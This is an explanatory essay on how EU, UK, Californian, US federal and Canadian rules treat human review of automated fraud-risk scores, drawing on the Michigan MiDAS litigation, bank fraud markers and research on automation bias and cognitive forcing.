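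The law firm DLA Piper (2026) asks how far the exception for fraud detection goes. The hard case is a score with two uses, such as a fraud score that a lender also uses to set credit limits. That system also evaluates creditworthiness, and the exception probably doesn't cover that use. The Act's preamble is narrower than Annex III because it mentions only fraud detection that EU law provides for. Courts can use the preamble to interpret Annex III, but not to change it.

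| What the model checks for fraud | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit claims, including family benefits that a tax authority pays | Yes | Annex III covers eligibility for essential public benefits |
| Card payments | Probably not | No category in Annex III covers them |
| Loan applications | Probably not | The exception for financial fraud applies |
| Claims on private insurance | Probably not | The insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies |
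| Tax returns | Probably not | Tax is not a benefit, and the preamble separates tax administration from law enforcement |
| Drivers' accounts on a ride-hailing app | Probably | A separate category covers AI that manages workers, including decisions to end their contracts |
| Companies' claims for public money | No | The benefits category protects only human beings |

The classification therefore doesn't depend on how serious the harm is. The Act's high-risk rules protect a parent whose childcare benefit is stopped, but not a customer who loses her only bank account because of a fraud score, though she can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. Banks have a good argument for lighter rules when they must stop a suspicious transfer within seconds. That argument is much weaker when they close an account, which can usually wait for an investigation, but the exception covers both.

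The Act also covers only AI, and its preamble excludes systems that merely carry out rules written by people. A data match like the one HMRC used to suspend child benefit would probably fall outside the Act, even though the match in effect decided the suspensions.

### Why a risk score is not a preparatory task

Article 6(3) of the Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, check past decisions for inconsistencies, or prepare for an assessment. A company that sells fraud scores to a benefit agency might argue that its model qualifies because it only prepares the case for an official.

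The European Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. Software can convert documents into text or detect duplicates without becoming high-risk, but the exemption for narrow procedural tasks does not cover scoring or ranking the items it sorts. The exemption for preparatory tasks does not cover software that evaluates an individual case or makes a recommendation about it.

Even if a score counted as preparation, the exemption would not apply, because an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as her reliability, behaviour or economic situation. A score for how likely a claimant is to be committing fraud does this. The rule makes sense because a profile, unlike an index that helps the official find a bank statement, gives him an opinion of the claimant before he has read the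 evidence. A customs model that scores consignments by route and contents is different because it evaluates goods.

The draft would, however, exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. This exemption relies on the handler opening the reports, but a fluent summary may persuade them not to. The exemption would probably no longer apply if the agency combined the summary with a fraud score, because the Commission treats components that jointly influence a decision as one system.

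The company that supplies the model decides for itself whether the model qualifies for an exemption. It must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to national authorities if they ask. The Commission's guidelines, even once final, can't bind the courts, so only the CJEU can settle what the exemptions mean.

### What the AI Act asks of designers and agencies

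Article 14 is addressed to the provider, the organisation that develops the system. It must design the system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer, the agency that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it uses high-risk AI to make or assist decisions about them.

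These articles address several conditions that make review fail. An agency that replaced experienced officers with temporary staff who couldn't interpret the evidence, as HMRC did, would have trouble showing that its reviewers were competent. A reviewer who knows only that a score is high, like the Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits, can't interpret the output. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires the reviewer to look for evidence the model lacked. The duty on automation bias is particularly weak, because a provider could claim to have met it with a warning on the screen, and reminders did little to stop the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alarm.

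Providers may also lack the information that Article 14 expects them to pass on. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that when a hiring system is built on another company's language model, gaps in what that company discloses can make it hard for the employer to oversee the system. An agency would have the same problem if its supplier used another company's model to produce case summaries.

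Article 86 may be the part of the EU AI Act that helps claimants most. If an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can demand an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. They don't have to prove that the human review was token, as they would under the GDPR's right to an explanation.

None of this yet binds a fraud reviewer's employer in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Article 86 was not postponed, but it has little to apply to until the rules defining high-risk systems take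 effect. The list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes no changes to Articles 14 or 26, so the standard of oversight stays the same.

The less strict duty now in force requires organisations to take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but since July the law has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of literacy.

Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. Some forms of social scoring have been banned since the same date, such as penalising people for behaviour in an unrelated part of their lives. A benefit-fraud model that scored claimants on data with no bearing on their claims could breach that ban even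 if an official reviewed its flags.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The old rule therefore applies to HMRC's suspensions in autumn 2025, and the new articles apply to those made since it resumed in March 2026.

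A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone who applies the test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. This suggests that a reviewer's involvement is less likely to be meaningful if the decision rests mostly on the profile. However, profiling is only one factor, and the Act doesn't say how much weight it carries. If profiling selects a case for review and a DWP official refuses the advance without seeing the score, the refusal isn't based on profiling, at least not directly. The Act leaves it unclear whether the use of profiling to select the case counts as part of reaching the decision.

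Like Article 22, the UK's general rules also appear to cover automatic approvals, such as the requests that DWP's system pays without review, because their wording is not limited to decisions with adverse effects. The parallel rules for police and prosecutors, in a section of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), use the same test but do have that limit.

If a decision is solely automated and significant, the organisation must tell the person about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The organisation may generally automate such decisions on any ordinary legal basis, but the conditions are stricter if the decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records. The stricter conditions matter to insurers and disability benefit agencies.

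Parliament did not exempt fraud screening from these safeguards. The 2025 Act lets private organisations use personal data to detect or prevent crime without weighing their interests against those of the person concerned, but an organisation that relies on this provision may not take significant decisions by automation alone. A bank that wants to close accounts automatically therefore needs another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires that weighing.

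The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and plans to follow it with a statutory code of practice. The consultation closed on 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* (2026). The ICO proposes to define "decision" broadly, as Wiggin's *Automated decision making* explains. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, which summarises the ICO's position on recruitment, says that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have authority to change it. If the same applies to fraud, an agency can't rely on an investigation that begins after it has stopped the payments.

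The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator reason to be specific. The Act also lets ministers settle some disputes by making regulations that specify which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

Benefit claimants have a further argument outside data protection law. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions, but an article in the barristers' magazine Counsel points out that the section presumes an official is responsible for the computer. The article suggests that too little human oversight could amount to an unlawful delegation of authority or an unlawful "fettering of discretion", in which an official who should exercise judgement follows a fixed rule instead. This argument could succeed even if the review was real enough to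 satisfy Article 22A.

### California's definition

California has the most exact definition of human involvement. Its privacy regulator's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must meet three conditions:

1. He knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
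2. He reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision.
3. He has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of them, the business must notify the consumer before using the technology, explain on request how it produced the decision, and let her opt out. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets her appeal to a human reviewer who considers what she submits and can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027, so these duties are not yet in force in December 2026.

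Fraud prevention gets no general exemption, but a business may leave information out of its notices and explanations if disclosing it would weaken the business's defenses against fraud. A customer might therefore learn that a fraud model led the business to refuse her, but not which data raised her score. Withholding that data makes the model harder to game, but also makes it harder for her to show that the model was wrong.

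The rules cover less fraud screening than the definition suggests. They apply to larger businesses but not to public agencies, and they cover decisions about financial services, housing, education, work and healthcare, but not insurance. Refusing someone a bank account would count as a decision about financial services, but the underlying privacy statute exempts personal data governed by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what banks hold about their customers. The clearest example of fraud screening that the rules do cover may be a ride-hailing company closing a driver's account for suspected fraud, because the rules apply to the suspension and termination of workers.

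### Government rules that don't depend on the reviewer

The United States has no general federal law on how private companies review fraud flags. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets the current rules for federal agencies' own AI. AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, a person's rights or access to public services, whether or not a human oversees it.

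The memorandum required agencies, by April 2026, to test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train their operators and ensure suitable human oversight. People harmed by an AI-enabled decision must have access to timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply, but its chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memorandum creates no right that a claimant could enforce in court, and it doesn't bind state bodies such as Michigan's unemployment agency.

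The phrase "principal basis" is unclear. A CMS model that only suggests which clinic to investigate probably isn't the principal basis for anything that later happens to the clinic. A decision to suspend payments largely because of a pattern in the billing data comes much closer to meeting that standard, even if lawyers and investigators made the decision.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids that difficulty by covering federal systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems that produce an assessment related to a decision. A fraud score is covered even if the official gives it little weight. The department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. The system may decide by itself at the lower two levels, but at the upper two, people must intervene at specified points and a person must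 make the final decision. The directive also requires training that enables staff to review and explain the system, but it doesn't define how much a person must do for the decision to count as theirs.

California's rules cover relatively few decisions, but they are precise about the quality of review, which Canada's broader rules leave vague.

### Three minutes and a supervisor

Suppose a reviewer sees the score, has three minutes for each flag and can refuse a case alone, but needs his supervisor's consent to clear one. At that speed, the 2,580 flags in the example of 100,000 claims would take him 129 hours. For each set of rules, the table assumes he works in the kind of organisation those rules cover.

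| Rules | Employer | Where the decision probably falls | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Benefit agency | High-risk whatever he does. Once the duties apply, the agency will struggle to show that he has enough authority and support | Whether an override that needs consent is enough, and whether "support" includes time |
| UK GDPR | Bank | Solely automated if he reads only the screen and consent is rare, so the bank owes the customer safeguards | How much weight profiling carries, and what the final guidance will require |
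| California | Ride-hailing company | Covered from January 2027, because he can't change the result himself | Whether authority to refuse counts as authority to "make" the decision, and how much analysis is needed |
| US federal memorandum | Federal benefit agency | High-impact, because the score is the main thing he has to go on | What counts as a "principal basis" |
| Canadian directive | Federal department | Covered, because the score assists him. At the upper levels, his signature may satisfy the rule | Whether a nominal reviewer has "made" the decision |

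Because the reviewer needs a supervisor's consent to clear a case, the supervisor sees only the cases that the reviewer wants to clear. When the reviewer refuses a claim, nobody with authority to clear it has considered it, and those are the cases in which a claimant would complain. This weakens any argument by the organisation that the reviewer and supervisor together can change any outcome because the supervisor has full authority to clear a case.

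Human review can still be adequate when the reviewer needs a supervisor's consent to override the score. Child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory mark, and screeners and supervisors together rejected a third of these marks. A court would probably want to know how often supervisors agree, how long approval takes, and whether asking for it counts against the reviewer.

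The time limit is harder to judge under any of these rules, because three minutes may be plenty for some flags, such as one caused by an obvious typing error. A reviewer who can spend longer on difficult cases can much more plausibly be said to be involved in the decision than one who must decide every case within three minutes.

### The reward for a nominal reviewer

Like Article 22, the rules in Britain and California give organisations an incentive to describe a token review as a real one, because their duties are lighter if the reviewer really decides. Lighter duties are sensible where the review is genuine, because a claimant whose case a person has already considered properly has less need of a right to human intervention. But where a token review is described as real, the claimant is worse off than if the decision were openly automated, because she gets no real review before the decision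 and no acknowledged right to one afterwards.

An organisation has more reason to pretend that a human made a decision when the law restricts automated decisions more tightly. In the EU, an automated decision may be unlawful. In Britain, the organisation usually only has to provide safeguards, so it has less reason to pretend. The exception is a British bank that relies on the "recognised legitimate interest" of preventing crime as its legal basis for using personal data. The law forbids the bank to automate decisions made on that basis, so the bank has broken the law if its reviewers had no real part in them.

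Open automation isn't necessarily better for honest claimants. Suppose an agency automatically refused all 2,580 flagged claims and spent the same 129 hours on people who objected. If three in ten claimants objected, each would get ten minutes of review instead of three. But if honest claimants objected at the same rate, 1,386 of the 1,980 would be refused without anyone looking at their cases. Losing the three-minute review would matter little to most of them if it was worthless, but a lot if it caught obvious mistakes.

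The AI Act removes the incentive to appoint a nominal reviewer, because no reviewer can take a high-risk system outside the Act. But its long transition period gives agencies a reason to postpone redesigning a flawed model. A benefit agency whose fraud model is in service before December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply. If it significantly changes the model's design after the rules start, they apply at once. An agency that discovers in 2028 that its model wrongly flags too many older claimants would therefore have to comply immediately if it made such a change to fix the problem. The courts may also have to settle whether retraining the model on better data counts as a significant change in its design.

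## Who answers for a wrong decision when a person signed it?

In May 2015 Michigan's unemployment agency found that Patti Cahoo had committed fraud and owed $34,475. She had last drawn benefits nearly two years earlier. An examiner had opened the case, and the agency's MiDAS computer system had posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and the agency's rules treated a failure to answer as fraud. The agency's fraud notices carried the name of its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, under the words "authorized by", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*.

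Who should answer for a wrong decision that a person signed depends on what answering means. A claimant may want reasons, a corrected decision, compensation, or discipline for whoever was at fault, and no single person can provide all of these. The official who has the file can explain the decision and perhaps correct it, but has no money for compensation. A legislature can pay compensation even if no one explains what went wrong in the claimant's case.

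### Who controls what

| Party | What it controls | What it usually owes in law | What would prove its part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model builder | The data, the indicators and often the standard forms | What it promised the buyer, plus design duties in the EU if the system is high-risk | Contract, design documents, test results, log of changes |
| Organisation that uses the score | Whether to use it, what a flag triggers, who has to prove what | Reasons, a way to appeal, correction, and compensation if the decision was unlawful | Written policy, letters to claimants, audits of refusals |
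| Manager | The threshold, staffing, time per flag, who may override | Duties to the employer, and only rarely anything to the claimant | Approvals, staffing plans, warnings received |
| Reviewer | What he looks up and what he decides, within those limits | Duties to the employer | Log of what he opened and changed, his notes |

The manager's responsibility is the hardest to prove. A manager who allows two and a half minutes per flag leaves reviewers no time to phone an employer. Every refusal will carry a reviewer's name, but the staffing decision may be recorded only in a spreadsheet. In HMRC's child benefit cases, staff examined a longer period of travel that nobody had even planned to use.

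British banks are a partial exception. Each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities, and regulators can fine a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. The fine doesn't compensate the customer.

### Blaming the nearest person

People often blame whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator, who may have had little control, protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame.

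Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and the designers had left out the gauge.

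Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's own automatic braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

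A fraud reviewer is in a similar position if he can see only the data that the model used, but he may be less likely to become a public scapegoat. Elish expects this kind of blame mainly after a sudden, highly publicised accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The operators could not see the fault, and investigators had traced the accidents to the manufacturer before the public learned of them. Wrong fraud findings also come to light slowly, and in Michigan the press mostly blamed the computer. Elish's argument is about public perceptions of blame, and she does not claim that courts assign liability in the same way.

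A reviewer's signature can also protect the organisation even if nobody blames the reviewer, because it may take the decision outside the rules on automated decisions.

Ben Green, who co-wrote the experimental study on risk scores for criminal defendants, made a broader version of this complaint in 2022. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He argued that the policies therefore do harm by making a faulty tool look safe enough to use and by letting agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green wants an agency to show, before using a tool, that the tool is appropriate and that evidence supports its form of oversight. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

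The evidence only partly supports Green. The child welfare screeners in Pennsylvania caught many wrong scores, so some reviewers can catch errors under some conditions. His proposal allows for this, since an agency with screeners like these could cite their record as evidence that its oversight works. But an agency asked for that evidence might instead remove the reviewers and claim that the model is accurate enough alone. The proposal therefore works only if the agency has to justify the model as strictly as the oversight.

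In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without saying what that person is meant to do. They distinguish nine roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting the dignity of the person affected, slowing a process down, and taking responsibility. These roles need different conditions and can conflict. A reviewer meant to correct errors needs evidence the model lacked and time to find it. One meant to protect the claimant's dignity has to hear from her, even if nothing she says changes the outcome. A reviewer with three minutes and no access to other records can do little except take responsibility, in the sense that his name goes on the letter.

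Their approach would make it possible to say that a review has failed. If an agency states that its reviewers are there to clear honest people, somebody can count how many they clear. An agency that says only that a person makes the final decision can meet that standard by having someone sign every refusal.

Requiring an official to sign a refusal still helps claimants, because they need someone to appeal to and the official can be asked why he refused. Michigan shows what happens without such an official. The letters that announced a fraud finding gave a phone number, but over 90% of calls to it went unanswered, according to the dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit. Claimants who did manage to appeal went before a judge without having the agency's records, so they did not know what they had to disprove.

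But this is an argument for having an official who can explain and reopen the case, and that official need not be the person who signed the refusal. The director's printed name gave claimants neither an explanation nor a way to reopen their cases. An agency could make one official answerable for explaining and correcting refusals, and make the manager who set the threshold and staffing answerable for how many refusals were wrong.

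### Michigan pays and its officials do not

Two lawsuits tested who was legally responsible for Michigan's fraud findings, most of which the agency later reversed. The plaintiffs in Bauserman sued the agency in state court. Those in Cahoo went to federal court and sued officials and contractors instead, because the federal civil rights statute does not let people sue a state for damages.

The plaintiffs in Bauserman sued in 2015 over what the State of Michigan (2022) itself later called the wrongful seizure of paychecks, tax refunds and other assets. The case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court allowed it to continue, but only for people whose money had been taken recently enough to meet the short deadline for suing the state. In July 2022 it held that they could seek damages for a breach of their right to due process under the state constitution. The settlement that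 followed depended on the legislature, which set aside $20 million that September, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports. The Court of Claims gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

Taxpayers therefore paid the settlement. Carr puts the class at about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. One of their lawyers said in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants* that all of them would get back more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic life event because of the accusation would get substantial extra payments.

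The settlement was generous to the people it covered, but the agency had acknowledged errors that affected more than 40,000 people, according to Associated Press' *Michigan judge approves $20M settlement over jobless claims error* (2023). Fewer than 8% of them were in the class. Just after hearing from a woman who objected because her claim had been denied, the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering at least 100% for those they could represent "given the limitations" that the Supreme Court had set, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024).

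Many of the others had their findings corrected. In a separate federal case, Zynda, the state agreed to suspend collections and review the findings from the automated period. After the review, the agency eventually reversed about 44,100 findings and refunded some $21 million. Far more people therefore had findings corrected than received compensation. But a refund only returns the money the agency took, and does not make up for a bankruptcy or years with a fraud finding on file.

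The plaintiffs in Cahoo first sued three contractors and nineteen agency staff, whom the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* lists by name. By 2021, the trial judge and the Sixth Circuit had narrowed the case to one claim, that the defendants had taken people's property without due process. The judge also refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone affected, because whether a notice had arrived was a separate question of fact for each person.

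He then dismissed three managers from the case. They had led debt collection, the bankruptcy unit, and the unit that phoned people who owed money. None had approved the policies or forms that the plaintiffs challenged. The manager of the bankruptcy unit had no training in assessing fraud, and her staff prepared files for bankruptcy cases without checking whether the fraud finding was right. The head of the phone unit had no power to stop a collection.

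These dismissals are the opposite of what a moral crumple zone would produce. The three managers dealt with the consequences of the fraud findings, sometimes directly with claimants, and the court dismissed the claims against them because they did not control how the agency made those findings. The ruling was fair to them, but it also shows how an organisation can pursue a false debt through several departments without anyone having to check whether the money was owed.

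The judge kept two senior officials in the case. Moffett-Massey had final authority over the forms and any changes to the system, although MiDAS was already running when she became director in 2014. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director, had headed the policy unit. He testified that he had recommended against the rules that produced fraud findings and that nobody had listened, but the record did not show whether he had told Moffett-Massey or her predecessor. After federal officials objected to automated findings in 2015, he drafted the letter defending the findings as legal, and Moffett-Massey signed it.

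In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled that neither had to stand trial. American officials have qualified immunity, so they pay damages only if earlier case law made clear that their conduct was unlawful. The same court had held in 2019 that any reasonable official would know not to cut off someone's benefits without notice and a hearing. But none of the four remaining plaintiffs had lost benefits that way. They received findings about past benefits, and the agency took their tax refunds or wages months or years later, after sending notices that offered an appeal. No earlier case clearly showed that such notices were inadequate, so the officials were immune. The court didn't decide whether they had violated the Constitution.

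The refusal to let the plaintiffs represent a larger group probably mattered, because the group might have included people whose current benefits had stopped, and the law behind their claims was much clearer. Another claimant, Suzette Heathcote, asked to join the case and revive the group claim, but both courts held that she had waited too long.

Judge Alice Batchelder dissented on immunity. In her view, the harm occurred when the agency declared the claimants guilty and imposed penalties, and a jury should decide whether the claimants had proper warning. The questionnaire never used the word "fraud". It asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the system ignored the answer "no". The system automatically found fraud if the claimant then gave "I needed the money" as her reason for believing she was entitled to benefits.

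The majority agreed that the program was hard to defend as policy. But it said it would have decided the same way if staff had done all the work by hand, so the use of a computer neither helped nor hurt the officials.

### What the contractors had controlled

The two companies still in the case were more exposed to liability than the officials, because private contractors do not have qualified immunity. FAST Enterprises had configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions had advised the agency and managed the project. Both argued that the agency had made every decision.

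In 2020 they also argued that at least four of the five plaintiffs at that time had not been harmed by automation, because human examiners had decided their cases. The judge could check this against the system's logs. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* explains that the logs showed "batch" beside any step the computer had taken and a login name beside any step a person had taken. The agency's witness said that an examiner had decided Kristen Mendyk's case, but the log showed "batch" beside the final steps, which took place within seconds of each other and between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

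In Michelle Davison's case, staff names appeared beside every step but one. The judge decided that this didn't affect whether she could sue, because staff applied the same rules as the computer, and those rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply. If the agency had sent the questionnaire to an old address, a person following the rule would have harmed her just as the computer would. A log of names can therefore prove that a person took each step without proving that the person had any choice.

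The companies' responsibility depended on what each had contributed. The agency alone controlled the rules, and FAST turned them into code. CSG had recommended averaging earnings when neither the claimant nor her employer supplied usable figures, and this practice led to many of the false findings. It had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty too harsh. But CSG had proposed that an examiner review the computer's recommendations, and had suggested clearer questionnaires, which the agency did not adopt.

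Under CSG's proposal for human review, an examiner who agreed with the computer could issue the decision, but one who disagreed would have to send it to a manager for approval. A person would then have reviewed every case in Michigan, but would have had a reason to agree with the computer. Yet the agency's request for bids, which CSG had helped to write, called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention".

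In 2021 the judge ruled that a jury could hold both companies responsible. An adviser can be liable for someone else's decision if it was foreseeable that the other person would follow the advice. The judge relied on an earlier case in which a probation department had recommended that an offender attend a treatment programme with religious content. The sentencing judge had the final say, but the department was still liable because judges naturally adopt such recommendations without investigating them. The 2021 judge distinguished a case in which a contractor had only reported facts about doctors to a licensing body, as its contract required, and had no influence over how the body used them.

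A company that sells risk scores resembles the contractor that reported on doctors if it only delivers a number. If it also recommends a threshold, writes the letters and knows that reviewers have two minutes per case, it is much closer to the probation department.

FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. The judge rejected this defence because it protects those who rely on the law as it stands, and Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims. FAST had also promised in its contract that its templates would comply with legal requirements. The ruling only allowed the claims to go to trial and did not find either company liable. The judge thought FAST had the stronger argument of the two, since it may have had little control over policy. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reports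 that the plaintiffs settled with the contractors and dropped the suit in January 2024, before the case reached a jury.

### When a bank accuses its customer

Banks can do comparable damage without any formal finding of fraud. A British bank that believes a customer has committed fraud can record a marker against her in a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. Other banks and lenders can see the marker for up to six years. Cifas tells its members not to refuse an application because of a marker alone, but a person with one may struggle to open an account anywhere.

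A customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decision binds the bank if she accepts it. In its decisions on markers, the ombudsman requires more than suspicion. It asks whether the bank had reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud, and whether the evidence was clear, relevant and rigorous enough for the bank to confidently report her to the police.

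Suppose a student receives £900 of stolen money and says that a buyer sent it for her old phone. To justify a fraud marker against her, the bank must show that the money was stolen and that she knew or suspected it. A model that recognises the payment pattern may be right about the money, but its flag is little evidence of what she knew. At the 23% precision in the example of 100,000 claims, a flag would not even establish that fraud was likely. The bank has to ask her, and look at the advertisement and messages if she has them. If the bank can't support the marker, the ombudsman can tell it to remove the marker and pay compensation.

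Closing an account is easier, because a bank can usually do so with notice under its terms and need not prove fraud. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, British law generally requires 90 days' notice and a specific explanation. There are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, so a customer whom the bank suspects of fraud may get no explanation, although she needs one most. If the bank has reported her to the authorities, it may commit an offence by telling her. The ombudsman can examine evidence that the bank withholds from her, so she may get the decision corrected without learning why the bank made it.

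### What the seller of the score owes

Regulators hold a bank responsible for using a risk score even if it bought the score from a vendor. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has applied its current principles on model risk since May 2024. They cover banks that are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Under these principles, a bank should satisfy itself that a vendor has validated a model as thoroughly as the bank would validate its own, check that the vendor's data and assumptions suit the bank's customers, and monitor the model's results using the bank's own outcomes. American regulators took a similar position in guidance they first issued in 2011.

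The last of the British requirements is the most useful for customers. A vendor may have tested its model at banks where 5% of transactions were fraudulent, but only 0.1% of the buyer's transactions are. In the earlier example, that difference reduced precision from 61% to 3%. But the bank owes these duties to its supervisor, and a customer can't enforce them. The bank also can't monitor the model properly if it counts every account it closed as a confirmed fraud.

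In Europe, the CJEU's reasoning in SCHUFA can also place duties on the vendor. If calculating the score counts as the automated decision, the vendor must have a legal ground for it, provide the safeguards the law requires, and explain to the customer how it reached the result. It can't meet these duties by pointing to the bank's reviewer, who plays no part in calculating the score.

If a breach of the GDPR causes a customer damage, including distress, she can claim compensation. If a vendor and a bank are both responsible for the same unlawful processing, she can recover the full amount from either, so she doesn't have to work out who was more to blame. The one that pays can seek a contribution from the other. But the vendor's calculation and the bank's closure of her account may not count as the same processing, and each company may argue that the other caused the damage. A vendor that only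 follows the bank's instructions has narrower liability, which is what FAST hoped for in Michigan.

The European and American courts applied different laws but asked similar questions about how far the client could be expected to follow what the company supplied. A vendor can reduce its legal risk by requiring clients to investigate before they act and checking that they do. It can also change its contracts to promise less and make the client bear the cost of any claim, which would protect the vendor without making decisions more accurate.

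## What makes human review change decisions?

To help reviewers catch wrong flags, an agency can change when they see the score, what they must write down, how many cases they get, and what happens to claimants awaiting a decision. Researchers have tested only a few of these measures, mostly on lay people. Much of the case for the others comes from failures at agencies that lacked them.

### Deciding before the score appears

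The agency can keep a high score from anchoring reviewers by showing it only after they have read the file and recorded whether they would pay. They may then change their minds, but both answers stay on record. Unlike blind review, this still gives reviewers the evidence in the score.

The method is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

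In the best-known test, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recommended a replacement, but a quarter of the time it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the advice at once. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forms of forcing worked about equally well.

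| Share who found the right ingredient | No advice | Advice at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, though people without any advice did much better. It made no significant difference overall. Judging by the averages, people's success rate when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain. The trade-off would be far more favourable in the example of 100,000 claims, where 77% of flags are wrong, but figures from a carbohydrate quiz can't be expected to carry over to fraud review.

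Forcing designs take effort to use, and participants rated them as more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so an agency that chose its software based on reviewers' preferences could easily choose the wrong one. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited most from forcing, yet they were the ones who liked it less than getting the advice immediately.

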